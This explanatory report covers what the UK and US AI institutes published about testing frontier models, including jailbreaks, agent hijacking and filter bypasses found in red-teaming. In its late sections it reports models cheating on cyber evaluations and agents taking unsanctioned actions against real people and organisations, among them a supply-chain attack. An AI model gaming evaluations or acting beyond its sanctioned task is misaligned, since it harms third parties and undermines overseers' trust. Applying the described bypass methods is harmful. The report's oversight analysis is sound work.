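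One institute's scores can shift between reports. In the o1 report, the institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet again as a comparison model, and its success rate on UK AISI's apprentice tasks rose from 36% to 46%. Its MLAgentBench score fell from 57.3% to 48.6%, and the earlier Sonnet's fell from 46.2% to 30.0%. Both models were the same versions as before, so the likely cause is the test itself. CAISI had raised the number of messages allowed in each attempt but had also limited the running time of the model's tools to two hours, which may have cut off slow attempts. The institutes did not explain the change in the report.

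The reports also contain some mistakes. The o1 report gives o1's score on the apprentice tasks as 46% in one place and 36% in another. NIST's summary uses 36%, which is probably right, though 36% of the 13 tasks that UK AISI counted is not a whole number. CAISI wrote that it ran nine MLAgentBench tasks on o1, but its table lists eight, and the average matches those eight. The Sonnet report gives the best comparison model's MLAgentBench score as 48% in its summary and 46.2% in its table.

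None of these slips changes the overall picture of either model. They show the value of publishing detailed results, which let an outsider find the errors with a calculator. Neither report includes UK AISI's biology results, so nobody outside government and the companies can check those.

### What the institutes left out

The largest omission is UK AISI's work on biology. Both reports state that the two institutes assessed the model's biological capabilities and that UK AISI was not publishing its findings "at this time". The reports give no reason and don't describe UK AISI's tests. The published American results show how well the models read DNA sequences, but not whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. In the Sonnet report, CAISI explained that it had looked only at practical research tasks and not at "unequivocally risky activities, such as biological weapons knowledge".

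In the cyber sections, UK AISI published scores for its private challenges but described only a few of the tasks. Keeping the other tasks secret protects the public and also preserves their value as tests, since published challenges could end up in the training data of later models.

The institutes also concealed their jailbreaks behind labels such as "Known Attack #1" and "Attack 2A", and noted that their two numbering systems were unrelated. A reader can learn how often a jailbreak worked and whether it came from a public source, but not what the testers typed. This is a good model for reporting an information hazard, because readers can see from the success rates how weak the safeguards were, while an attacker gets almost no help from them.

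The safeguard tests were narrow, however. According to NIST's summary, CAISI tested the safeguards built into the model. The institutes did not assess measures outside the AI system, such as account monitoring. They published no safeguard results for o1. The early version of o1 lacked some planned safeguards, so tests might have revealed little about the public model, but the institutes did not say whether this was why they published none.

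The o1 report also leaves out some expert judgement. Specialists from CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of o1's attempts at the hacking challenges and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the model's strengths might mean for real attacks. The report mentions that they gave these opinions but doesn't describe them, although a policymaker might have found them more useful than the scores.

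Both reports are based on testing, with no sign of document review, and neither covers the developer's unpublished evidence. The institutes did not say whether they had read Anthropic's or OpenAI's internal test results, whether those results matched their own, or whether the developer's public account was fair. They also did not report what either company changed after receiving their findings.

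An appendix to the Sonnet report shows that Anthropic gave CAISI a model with reduced safeguards, an unreleased "helpful-only" version of the upgraded Sonnet. CAISI used it to grade answers to harmful requests, because an ordinary model might have refused to grade the worst ones. The report doesn't say whether CAISI also used it to measure what Sonnet could do without its refusals.

### The disclaimers

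Near the start of each report, the institutes warned readers not to take the results as an indication of whether a model "is safe or appropriate for release". They called the findings preliminary and the assessment partial, and said that judging the risk would require other information. They added that the comparisons between models were not reliable enough to rank them.

That October the AI Security Institute had called the science of evaluation "too nascent" to certify a system as safe, and the reports give good reasons to agree. The testers had little time, used simple software around the models and spent far less on each task than hiring a human would have cost, so a patient user might get more out of the same model.

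*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, drew broad conclusions from the Sonnet report. It argued that the report revealed "significant shortcomings" and raised alarming questions about the state of AI safety. The group had a point about safeguards, because the jailbreaks had worked on most requests. The biology results are much weaker support, because a model that matches experts on questions about DNA sequences may still be of little use to someone trying to make a weapon. CAISI called for laboratory studies of how much models help people with real experiments.

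A company would be wrong to cite either report as a finding that its model is safe. OpenAI's o1 performed about as well as existing models on most of the published tests, but the institutes did not publish the UK biology results, which may have been the most important for safety.

### Three sentences from the o1 report

The scale of public statements introduced earlier runs from silence (step 0) to confirmation of a withheld passage (step 5). Three sentences from the o1 report show how much disclosure can vary within one document.

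CAISI wrote that o1 had "an estimated Pass@10 success rate of 45% across the tasks" in Cybench. "Pass@10" means that the model solved a task at least once in ten attempts. The institute published this finding on a named model, so it belongs at step 4. Readers can check much of it because the challenges are public and the report has a table of results for each one, where they can count the 18 solved challenges that make up 45% of the 40. An outside researcher could also have run the released o1 on the same challenges to see whether the result was plausible, but would not have had the early version that CAISI tested. The report also does not provide the records of that version's attempts.

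The sentence "UK AISI is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time" in the o1 report refers to biology. It is only at step 1, because it reveals that a test took place but nothing about the result. A reader can't check the questions, the scores or the reason for withholding them. The same sentence appears in the Sonnet report, which suggests a general policy on biology more than an alarming discovery about o1.

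The institutes also wrote that the tested version "did not have the full set of mitigations" that the public version would have. This statement is also at step 1 because it describes the conditions of the test and gives no result, though it resembles an attestation in that it concerns something OpenAI knew and the public did not. The part about the public version depends on OpenAI's plans. The report came out after the release, but the institutes did not say which safeguards were missing or whether they had confirmed that OpenAI later added them. Readers must therefore trust OpenAI about how the two versions differed.

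No sentence in either report reaches step 5. The institutes vouched for their own experiments and nothing else.

### Why there were no more

The institutes expected to continue their joint testing. Both of NIST's summaries end with a plan to expand the testing "in further exercises", and the Sonnet report promised more extensive tests after release. But UK AISI's *Blog*, which covers its publications up to late October 2026, lists no other joint report on a model tested before release.

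In July 2026, the two institutes published the closest successor to these reports, a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model trailed the leading closed American models. The assessment's title calls it "preliminary" and does not mention testing before deployment. The assessment covers only cyber capabilities, whereas the 2024 reports covered at least three domains.

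Neither institute appears to have explained publicly why the format ended. The o1 report came out a month before President Trump took office, and the changes at CAISI that followed make a political cause plausible. But the reports were also long and took a lot of work, the companies may have preferred less detail, and the institutes may have wanted their staff to do other research instead.

The two institutes have stopped publishing joint accounts of what they find in pre-release tests, although both went on testing unreleased models. UK AISI has also continued to publish its own evaluations.

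## What did the 2025 disclosures about safeguard testing add?

The joint reports of 2024 showed how often jailbreaks worked, but not what the developers changed afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic provided some of that information on 12 September 2025, when each published an account of how CAISI and UK AISI had attacked its safeguards. UK AISI published a short companion post the same day, and CAISI published a notice on 25 September.

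OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes what the testers were attacking, which was several layers of protection against biological misuse. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast filter then picks out conversations about biology, and a slower monitor checks those conversations to determine whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also bans people who keep making dangerous requests. A jailbreak may get past one layer and fail at the next, so its seriousness depends on how many layers it defeats.

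### What the testers found at OpenAI

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and act on sites where its user has logged in. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

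CAISI's team first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with agent hijacking, an attack that feeds an AI agent malicious instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

This is the most complete finding in either company's post, since OpenAI gave the number of flaws, their consequence, the attack's success rate and the repair time. The main omission is how long users were at risk. CAISI was by then attacking the released product, so the flaws were probably in software that customers were already using. OpenAI did not say when CAISI found them, or whether OpenAI had looked for signs that anyone else had exploited them.

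From May 2025, UK AISI's red-teaming and biosecurity specialists used the inside access described earlier to look for universal jailbreaks against the biological misuse safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI counted "more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports". Some led to engineering changes in the product, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to extra training for the filters. UK AISI also found configuration faults that let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI gave no repair times for any of these problems.

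OpenAI's system cards from that summer are more precise on some points. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, reports seven universal attacks that the government testers found over four rounds of testing and patching. OpenAI had patched all seven and planned to let the testers try again on the updated system, so it launched the product before they had checked the final repairs. OpenAI also supplied the biological questions that the testers tried to get answered. That is a sensible way to handle dangerous questions, but it means OpenAI helped decide what the test could reveal.

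Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5 card that UK AISI had found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's trained refusals without making its answers any worse. The monitor flagged the output of most of them, but one evaded every layer of the biological safeguards. OpenAI wrote that this jailbreak "is being patched", which means it released GPT-5 before finishing the repair. It argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account. That reassurance applies less to an attacker who obtains a finished jailbreak from somebody else.

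The figures are hard to total because OpenAI did not say whether the dozen or more reports in its September post included the seven attacks from July or the unpatched one from August.

### What they found at Anthropic

Both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that check what users send to a model and what it answers. Anthropic gave them several early versions, which they tested on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. They kept testing after release and got access to newer versions as Anthropic improved the filters. Anthropic also gave them the internal material listed earlier.

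Anthropic described five kinds of weakness and what it did about each.

| Kind of weakness | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions to mislead an AI system | Patched |
| A universal jailbreak that evaded the standard detection methods | Restructured the safeguards |
| Requests disguised with ciphers and similar techniques | Improved detection |
| Universal jailbreaks that disguised both requests and answers | Made targeted improvements to the filters |
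| A universal jailbreak produced by an automated attack system | Was using it to improve the safeguards |

Anthropic offered these as examples, so the total may be higher. It gave no success rates or repair times. It credited most of the discoveries to "government red-teamers", so readers cannot tell which institute made them.

The restructuring is the most informative item. Anthropic decided that blocking one jailbreak would leave the underlying weakness in place, so it changed the design. Four months earlier, its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) had estimated that the company could often adjust its filters in one to ten days, but that a fundamental flaw might require new defences and take weeks to months to fix. If the restructuring took that long, Anthropic may have relied on a temporary fix in the meantime, or had none. It did not describe the new design.

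Anthropic's claim that its improved detection could block disguised content "regardless of encoding method" goes further than its evidence, because nobody can test every possible disguise. The institutes were in a good position to comment but have not publicly endorsed the claim.

### Why inside knowledge and repeated tests find more

OpenAI hired or invited several other groups to attack GPT-5's biological safeguards, and the results in the OpenAI card allow a rough comparison:

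- Nineteen people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours on the task and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Only three contained information useful for developing a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked those.
- Participants on Gray Swan, a red-teaming platform, made 28,367 attempts. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples of their successful jailbreaks and found none that would have got harmful content past the monitor.
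- FAR.AI, a nonprofit, spent 80 hours over one week and found a possible way past the monitoring, but it made the model's answers much worse.
- UK AISI, with months of work and inside knowledge, found the jailbreak that evaded every layer.

This was not a controlled experiment. UK AISI's testers may have been better at the job, and OpenAI did not report how many hours those testers spent. But inside access would likely help, because an outsider whose attack fails often cannot tell which layer stopped it. UK AISI could switch off some layers, look for a weakness in the rest, and then work on getting past them all together.

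Feedback also helps testers get past safeguards. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to get an earlier filtered model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the filters on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed an average of 50 hours. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automated grader. The government testers had even better feedback because they could see live filter scores.

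Outsiders may also run out of time or accounts. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent, it sent two days of red-teaming traffic through its normal enforcement process, and its staff banned every active tester. UK AISI had arranged for OpenAI to turn off the bans.

Repeated tests catch mistakes by both developers and testers. A developer's fix may block the exact attack in a report but miss a close variant, which testers will discover only if they try again. Testers can also misjudge the flaws they find. If CAISI had stopped after its first look at ChatGPT Agent, it would have reported two flaws as harmless.

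If a developer keeps the details of its filters secret but announces that outside experts spent a week attacking them and failed, the filters may be strong, or the experts may not have known where to look for weaknesses. If well-informed testers fail after several months, that is much better evidence that the filters are strong. It also gives some idea of what would happen if the design leaked, because the testers already know much of what a leak would reveal.

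The number of repaired flaws is a poor guide to how many remain. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that after OpenAI fixed the flaws its testers had found, it was unclear how hard it would be to find new ones. Tests of later models suggest that many remain. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.6 that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI dealt with the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

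A more useful measure is how much effort the latest successful attack took. Developers can publish this without explaining the attack. OpenAI partly did so in September 2025, when it wrote that by the end of the most intensive period of testing, universal attacks on the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings while testers were developing them. It did not give the number of hours or warnings, or any figures from the start of the work, so readers cannot measure the improvement.

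### The accounts line by line

The table compares what the companies reported with what the institutes confirmed in their own September publications.

| Claim | Made by | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institutes tested the companies' systems | Both companies | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Testers had non-public tools and information | Both companies | Confirmed in general terms | Not mentioned |
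| The work led to security improvements | Both companies | Mentioned only as a purpose of the work | Confirmed in general terms |
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, fixed in one business day | OpenAI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| More than a dozen reports on biological safeguards | OpenAI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger | OpenAI, as UK AISI's view | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
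| Five kinds of weakness in the classifiers | Anthropic | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic restructured its safeguards | Anthropic | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Only the developers published specific findings. The AI Security Institute wrote that it worked with the companies to find and repair vulnerabilities, and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. CAISI's notice, published by NIST, went slightly further by referring to "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations", but it named no product or flaw.

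Both institutes gave the companies' posts some credibility by recommending them. They would probably not have recommended a post if they knew that a central claim was false, and their staff had seen the flaws for themselves. But neither institute stated that the accounts were accurate or complete, so the recommendations fall well short of an attestation. On the scale introduced earlier, the companies' posts are at step 3 (findings on named models, told by the developer), and the institutes added little above step 1.

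The need to hide attacks explains only some of this reticence. UK AISI could have said in its own post that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger. This would not have helped attackers, and OpenAI had already published it as the institute's view. UK AISI may have been wary of seeming to endorse a product, given its policy of not declaring systems safe, but readers had only OpenAI's account of the institute's opinion.

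Relying on one account also makes errors harder to catch. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* said OpenAI's engineers at first believed the ChatGPT Agent flaws were useless, whereas OpenAI had attributed that belief to CAISI. It also listed training data among the things the companies had shared, which neither company had claimed. An account from CAISI would have given reporters something to check against. In 2026, teiss' *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* still used Anthropic's September post to explain CAISI's access to the company's models.

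The accounts reveal little about which weaknesses remained unfixed. Anthropic came closest to disclosing one, because it did not claim to have fixed the jailbreak from the automated attack system. In September, OpenAI listed no open weaknesses and did not mention the jailbreak it had been patching when it released GPT-5. But it reported measuring and improving its monitoring against a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks, which may have included that one.

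### Coordinated disclosure or controlled publicity?

The companies' defenders can point to ordinary software security, where people normally keep quiet about a flaw until it is fixed. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the vendor gets a limited time to repair it, and the researcher then publishes. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes an embargo of a few months as the traditional norm, during which researchers could still warn others affected. CERT/CC, an American coordination centre, has taken in reports since 1988, arranged repairs across companies and published advisories once the fixes were out.

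Much of what happened in 2025 fits this model. The testers reported flaws privately, the companies fixed most of them before describing them, and nobody published a working attack. OpenAI gave the usual reason for secrecy in its ChatGPT Agent card, where it withheld details of a separate set of prompt-injection tests to avoid "providing a roadmap for future attackers". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised that card and the outside red-teaming behind it for "valuable transparency".

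Around the time of the September posts, UK AISI worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on *From bugs to bypasses*, which considers how to adapt vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies recommended that disclosure programmes have a clear scope and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They left open how public such programmes should be and how to judge the severity of a weakness.

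Rules written for software don't suit AI flaws well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that data shapes machine-learning models more than a programmer's logic does, which makes their flaws harder to identify precisely. A developer may block one jailbreak without knowing whether it has removed the cause, so it is harder to be sure of a fix than with most software bugs. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". These difficulties justify keeping some methods secret for longer, but they also make it more important that someone other than the developer confirms a repair works.

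On this point, the September accounts look more like controlled publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic chose which flaws to describe, judged their own fixes and decided when to publish. Neither the companies nor the institutes mentioned a deadline after which an institute would disclose a flaw that a developer had failed to fix. In software, such a deadline gives vendors a reason to fix flaws and assures the public that it will eventually hear about them.

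Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that confidentiality rules at AI companies can be even stricter. Anthropic's bounty programme pays outside researchers to find weapons-related jailbreaks, but bars them from disclosing even resolved flaws without the company's consent. OpenAI's programme covers all findings with a non-disclosure agreement. Both authors have a stake in these rules, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. The institutes' own agreements are unpublished, so it is unclear whether they include the same terms.

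OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed problems they had not yet solved. OpenAI disclosed the unpatched jailbreak on the day it released GPT-5, despite commercial reasons not to, and Anthropic volunteered a weakness it was still working on. The private part of coordinated disclosure seems to have worked fairly well in 2025, but the public part was largely missing, since no independent body published an advisory on what the testers had found and whether the repairs had held.

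Such an advisory need not reveal an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation publish figures for each model on how many jailbreaks researchers find, how severe they are and how long developers take to fix them. Anthropic has since become more open in one area, cyber jailbreaks. Its 2026 programme for finding them in Claude Fable 5 lets researchers take part without a non-disclosure agreement and publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company.

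## What else has each institute published, and about which models?

Besides the joint reports of 2024 and the notices of September 2025, each institute has published its own evaluations. UK AISI at first withheld the names of the models it tested, but now often gives them. CAISI names the models it reports on, but every evaluation it has published since taking that name in June 2025 has focused on a Chinese model.

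### Colour names and pooled results

UK AISI (2024) published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, the day before an AI summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted. Its staff had tested publicly available models in April, according to the AI Security Institute's progress report. They called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow and did not name their developers.

Later accounts differ on how many models there were. The original post covers five, but the AI Security Institute wrote that October that it had reported on four. The smaller number probably comes from the safeguard tests, whose results leave out Yellow. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024) said that the institute tested five models and that four had weak safeguards.

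The tests covered four subjects:

- **Chemistry and biology.** The models answered more than 600 private questions by experts. Most did about as well as human specialists, who had web search and up to an hour per question.
- **Cyber security.** The best models solved more than half of 83 hacking challenges meant for high-school students but made little progress on 12 meant for university students.
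- **Working alone.** Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of tasks that would take a software engineer less than an hour. No model completed a task from the longer set, some of which would take a person up to 20 hours.
- **Safeguards.** With UK AISI's own simple attacks, all four models complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on similar harmless questions.

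The model called Green complied with up to 28% of one set of harmful questions without any attack. This result would have mattered most to users, but Green's users could not learn that it was the model they were using because UK AISI identified the models only by colour. UK AISI did give each developer the detailed findings for its own model.

Three days before the post, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had criticised this kind of testing. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, it argued that developers can game an evaluation, for instance by training a model on the questions. UK AISI had partly guarded against this by writing ten hacking challenges of its own, which could not have been in any model's training data. The models did about as well on these as on the public ones.

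AISI's next broad account, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, pools two years of the institute's evaluations. Its best-known finding is that the time UK AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

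Pooling suits a report on trends, because readers don't need each model's name to see whether safeguards are improving. It is less useful for comparing companies. The government said that protection "still varies across companies" but did not say which ones were behind.

### Named models on simulated networks

UK AISI had begun naming models again by then. In November 2025 it published its behaviour tests of the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5, along with tests of two other Claude models. Its most detailed results on named models came in 2026 and concern hacking.

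In April 2026 the UK's AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, about a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release. The testers first gave the model separate hacking challenges. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

UK AISI then ran Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. UK AISI pointed out that the model got stuck on the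 ordinary computers that came first, so the result does not show that it is bad at attacking such equipment.

The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones because it had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. But the testers limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and its performance was still improving at the limit, so an attacker who let it process more text might get better results than the testers did.

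UK AISI's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed on 30 April. It was the second model to finish the attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Willison (2026), in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, noted that, unlike Mythos, GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone. The tests put it at a similar level to a model that Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier as too dangerous for general release. The public might not be able to use GPT-5.5 as UK AISI did, though, because OpenAI adds filters to the version it sells.

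A model's published score can go out of date while its name stays the same. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* updated the figures in May. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. GPT-5.5 had also finished it in three. The rise may be partly luck, since ten attempts are few, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower three times, which no model had done before.

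The same post estimates how quickly these skills are growing. UK AISI rated hacking tasks by how long an expert would need to do them, then measured the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more and the two models solved nearly all of them.

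Cheating is another reason for caution about the scores. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for a skill it did not use.

### The incident of July 2026

UK AISI has also reported a failure in its own testing. In 122 runs in July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. According to UK AISI's summary of its incident report, the agents did this during a routine cyber evaluation, and their actions were sustained and "directed at real people and organisations". On 1 October the institute described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Three weeks later it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack on software or services that other organisations rely on.

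An accident during a hacking test is poor evidence of how often the same model would misbehave in ordinary use, since the agents were there to attack something. Simulations measure that better, and in September UK AISI published a simulation study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The institute's decision to publish the accident suggests that it is willing to report its own failures, even though developers lend it dangerous models on the understanding that it can contain them.

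### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models responded to 8%.

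CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as comparable American models, and cost more to use. It based the cost finding on a single American model, which was 35% cheaper on average for similar performance.

In December 2025, CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American models. CAISI described it as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, but the results in its own table are more mixed. Kimi matched the older model on one hacking benchmark, at 40%, and did much better on another, scoring 50.5% against 36.7%. It also narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests.

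CAISI's next report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, appeared on 1 May 2026, and its main finding was that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get this figure, CAISI (2026) used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

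p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI fitted these values to the test results and converted each model's ability into a score. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 got 999. On a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, that gap would give Opus about a three-in-four chance. CAISI then looked for the American model with similar ability to DeepSeek's, which was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

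DeepSeek's own results show its model matching American ones only two months old. Both accounts may be accurate, because they are based on different tests. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 91%. On a private CAISI test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 60%. A single ability score hides such differences, and the size of the lag depends on which tests go into the score and how much each counts.

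CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and gave equal weight to each of five subjects. It also reran one of DeepSeek's published tests and got the same result, which makes a faulty setup less likely. But outsiders can't check the private test, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only part of the hacking benchmark.

CAISI (2026) released its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July. CAISI found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, the gap was about four months. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks on real software flaws as a technical task.

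CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the safeguards of American and Chinese models under different conditions. CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers provide to the public, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers and added no filters. That comparison is right for a company that plans to host GLM-5.2 itself, but it may mislead someone who uses Z.ai's own service, where CAISI warned that results might differ. CAISI also noted that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks.

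Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment of Moonshot's model. On UK AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished one attempt in ten, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the institutes ran only some of their tests because of how the company hosted the model. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability comes from one benchmark of 41 tasks, on which Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on that benchmark earlier that month, and the institutes did not explain the difference, but it is too small to affect the conclusion that Kimi K3 was better at hacking.

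### American models as comparisons

CAISI's reports on Chinese models also contain many results for American ones, because CAISI has to publish scores for OpenAI and Anthropic models to show how far behind DeepSeek or Z.ai is. In the GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on the benchmark of attacks on real software flaws, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 came first with 70.5%, and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%.

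These findings belong at step 4 of the scale because they name the models and are in the institute's own words, even though the models were not the subject of the report. CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of the American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the companies must have given CAISI special access or permission.

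The reports do not discuss the American models' dangers. CAISI gives Mythos Preview's score in a table but does not describe what the model could do to a real network, which UK AISI had done in April. The Kimi K3 assessment gives even less detail, because its written findings group the American models together without naming them.

### Published against completed

By 5 May 2026, NIST had counted more than 40 evaluations by CAISI, but CAISI had published five reports whose main purpose was to evaluate named models: the two joint reports of 2024, and one each on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek's earlier models.

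The count of five is based on NIST's list of CAISI's posts as of early June 2026. The count excludes posts about methods, agreements and guidance, and the 2024 trial on Meta's Llama model. Five is a minimum because NIST's list omits the Kimi K2 Thinking report, which has its own page on NIST's website, and may omit others.

The proportion also depends on what NIST meant by an evaluation. Its sentence about "more than 40 such evaluations" directly follows a description of testing under agreements with developers. If the figure covers only that kind of testing, the reports on Chinese models don't count towards it, and CAISI had published two out of more than 40. If NIST counted each model separately, the published share would be higher, because the first DeepSeek report alone covers seven models. Either way, NIST's list contains no report after December 2024 devoted to an unreleased American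 model.

A similar count for Britain gives a larger share. The titles and summaries in UK AISI's list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, name 12 of the more than 30 models that its parent department reported the institute had tested. Nine of the 12 are American, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. None comes from Google, although Google DeepMind was apparently the first company to give the institute early access.

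The table covers the main publications about model tests and leaves out tools and general research. The last column uses the scale introduced earlier. Step 1 is a statement only that a test took place, step 2 is findings with no model named, and step 4 is the institute's own findings on a named model.

| Date | Institute | Models named | Tested before release? | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | UK AISI | No: five colour names | No | 2 |
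| Nov 2024 | Both | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Yes | 4 |
| Dec 2024 | Both | o1 | Yes | 4 |
| Sept 2025 | Both, in separate notices | No findings given | Some | 1 |
| Sept 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | No | 4 |
| Nov 2025 | UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 only | 4 |
| Dec 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | No | 4 |
| Dec 2025 | UK AISI | No: pooled trends | Pooled | 2 |
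| Apr 2026 | UK AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | 4 |
| Apr 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-5.5 | Published after release | 4 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 4 |
| May 2026 | UK AISI | Mythos Preview (newer version) and GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview not on general release | 4 |
| July 2026 | AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | No | 4 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | No, but before the weights were public | 4 |
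| Sept 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Published after release | 4 |
| Oct 2026 | UK AISI | Mythos 5 | Analysis of the July incident | 4 |

### Confidentiality or political preference?

CAISI has published reports about Chinese models but almost nothing about what it found in unreleased American ones. One possible reason is that American developers lend CAISI their models under agreements whose terms are secret and may require it to keep the results confidential. CAISI has no such obligation to DeepSeek or Z.ai, because it downloaded their models from a public website.

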